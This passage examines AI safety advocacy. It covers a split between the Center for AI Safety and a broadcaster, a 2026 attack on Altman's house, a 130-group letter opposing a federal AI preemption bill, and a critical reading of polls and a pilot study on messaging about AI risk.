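The Center for AI Safety agreed with Sherman about the danger of AI but parted with him over his podcast remark about burning down AI laboratories. It said the "connotation" of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman had spent decades in television and wanted to rouse his listeners. The center also needs the trust of scientists and officials, who might not invite it back if they associated it with arson. Both sides had sensible ideas about how to talk about an emergency, and discussing them before he was hired might have prevented the split.

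The center's caution looked more justified after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Many social media users with no apparent link to AI safety cheered the attack.

Transformer treats the attack as another argument for a broad movement, which would give angry people something more useful to do. It notes that the climate movement grew large without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is suggestive at best, because climate campaigners rarely say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years. A larger movement would also include more people whose words nobody can check, so its members would need a shared understanding of what not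 to say.

Sherman and Hendrycks both signed the statement against Anthropic in November 2026. They could cooperate on this even though they had failed to work together as colleagues, because signing the same statement did not make the center answerable for what Sherman said next.

### A letter from 130 groups

On 18 June 2026 more than 130 American organisations asked the congressional leaders of both parties to reject the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They objected that the bill would override the states' own rules on AI, and they expected this to freeze state regulation for three years. A Republican and a Democrat had introduced the bill together.

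Demand Progress convened the coalition described in its *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The coalition's members include the service workers' union SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen, Common Cause, the Center for Biological Diversity and the women's group UltraViolet Action. None of these exists mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. In arguing against the bill, Demand Progress' policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, cited chatbots that flirt with children or push them towards suicide, pornographic deepfakes, and automated decisions about health, jobs and the military.

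The letter makes a narrower argument. Supporters of pre-emption say companies will face a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The groups replied that states had passed very few such laws, had deliberately kept them consistent, and were the only authorities in the country protecting people from harm by AI. A union and a conservation charity can both accept this argument without agreeing on which state laws are good. Someone worried only about superintelligence could accept it too, to protect state rules on the most powerful models.

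A coalition against a bill is easier to form than one for it, because everyone who votes no gets the same result. The coalition would be tested if the bill's sponsors offered to exempt state laws on child safety and deepfakes. Several of the groups would then have much less reason to object, even though the bill might still override a state law on catastrophic risk. Leicht fears this kind of outcome. McCoy could answer that without the unions and consumer groups, nobody would have offered a concession.

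The letter's effect is hard to isolate because Demand Progress had already been campaigning against earlier attempts to block state laws. One of those attempts failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. State officials and child safety campaigners had opposed the moratorium alongside groups like Demand Progress, and senators had their own reasons to reject it. The vote shows that politicians who disagree on most other issues can defeat a proposal together without discussing extinction.

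### What the public responds to

The dispute between McCoy and Leicht depends partly on what moves ordinary people, and the polling on this is mixed. American voters are unhappy about AI. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, AI had a worse balance of positive and negative views than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Seismic also tested messages that year, and those about existential risk did worst, while those about jobs and children did best.

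People may think that AI could kill everyone and still not worry much about it. Wilson summarises a 2023 survey of Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 72% worried about AI little or not at all. In the same survey, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 22% thought it moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. In a YouGov poll, 17% called extinction from AI very likely and another 27% somewhat likely.

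Wilson takes this to mean that the public has not grasped the implications and that campaigners should explain them, which is close to the deficit model. But people may also choose "somewhat likely" on a questionnaire without holding much of a belief, or they may see nothing they could do. Sherman favours the last explanation. He thinks the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them that they can make a difference.

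Wilson tested the effect of short explanations in a pilot study of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 from a recruitment website. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts. One listed experts' warnings, another explained how an AI might pursue its goals too literally, a third used an analogy to introduce superintelligence, and the last told a story of people gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

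Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Wilson did not measure people's concern before they read the text, but asked them afterward how much it had changed, and some may have reported a change out of politeness. There was also no comparison group that read something unrelated. Field's experiment with AI experts included such a group and found no clear effect, though experts may be harder to persuade than the public.

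Wilson also cites a "medium" effect size (Cohen's *f* = 0.228) as evidence that the texts shifted people's concern, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another. With about 25 readers per text, differences that large would arise by chance roughly 18% of the time. The story about gradually losing control had the largest average effect and the explanation of literal goals had the smallest, but the study cannot show that one is better than the other.

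ControlAI's success with the word "extinction" is compatible with Seismic's results, because British lawmakers could hear the argument at length and ask questions, while people who see a short message online cannot. Campaigners would need to test the same message on different audiences and at different lengths to know when to lead with extinction and when to lead with jobs.

Some of them complain that AI safety has nothing like Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies what different parts of the public value and whom they trust, and advises other campaigners. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, says this is because people in the field tend not to act without "absolute concrete proof" that something will work. Hardly anyone has tried this kind of outreach, so nobody can have that proof.

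Better tests need not be expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 readers, so recruiting 800 at the same rate would cost about $1,260. With 800 readers, a researcher could give some of them an unrelated article and ask everyone a month later whether they had written to a politician.
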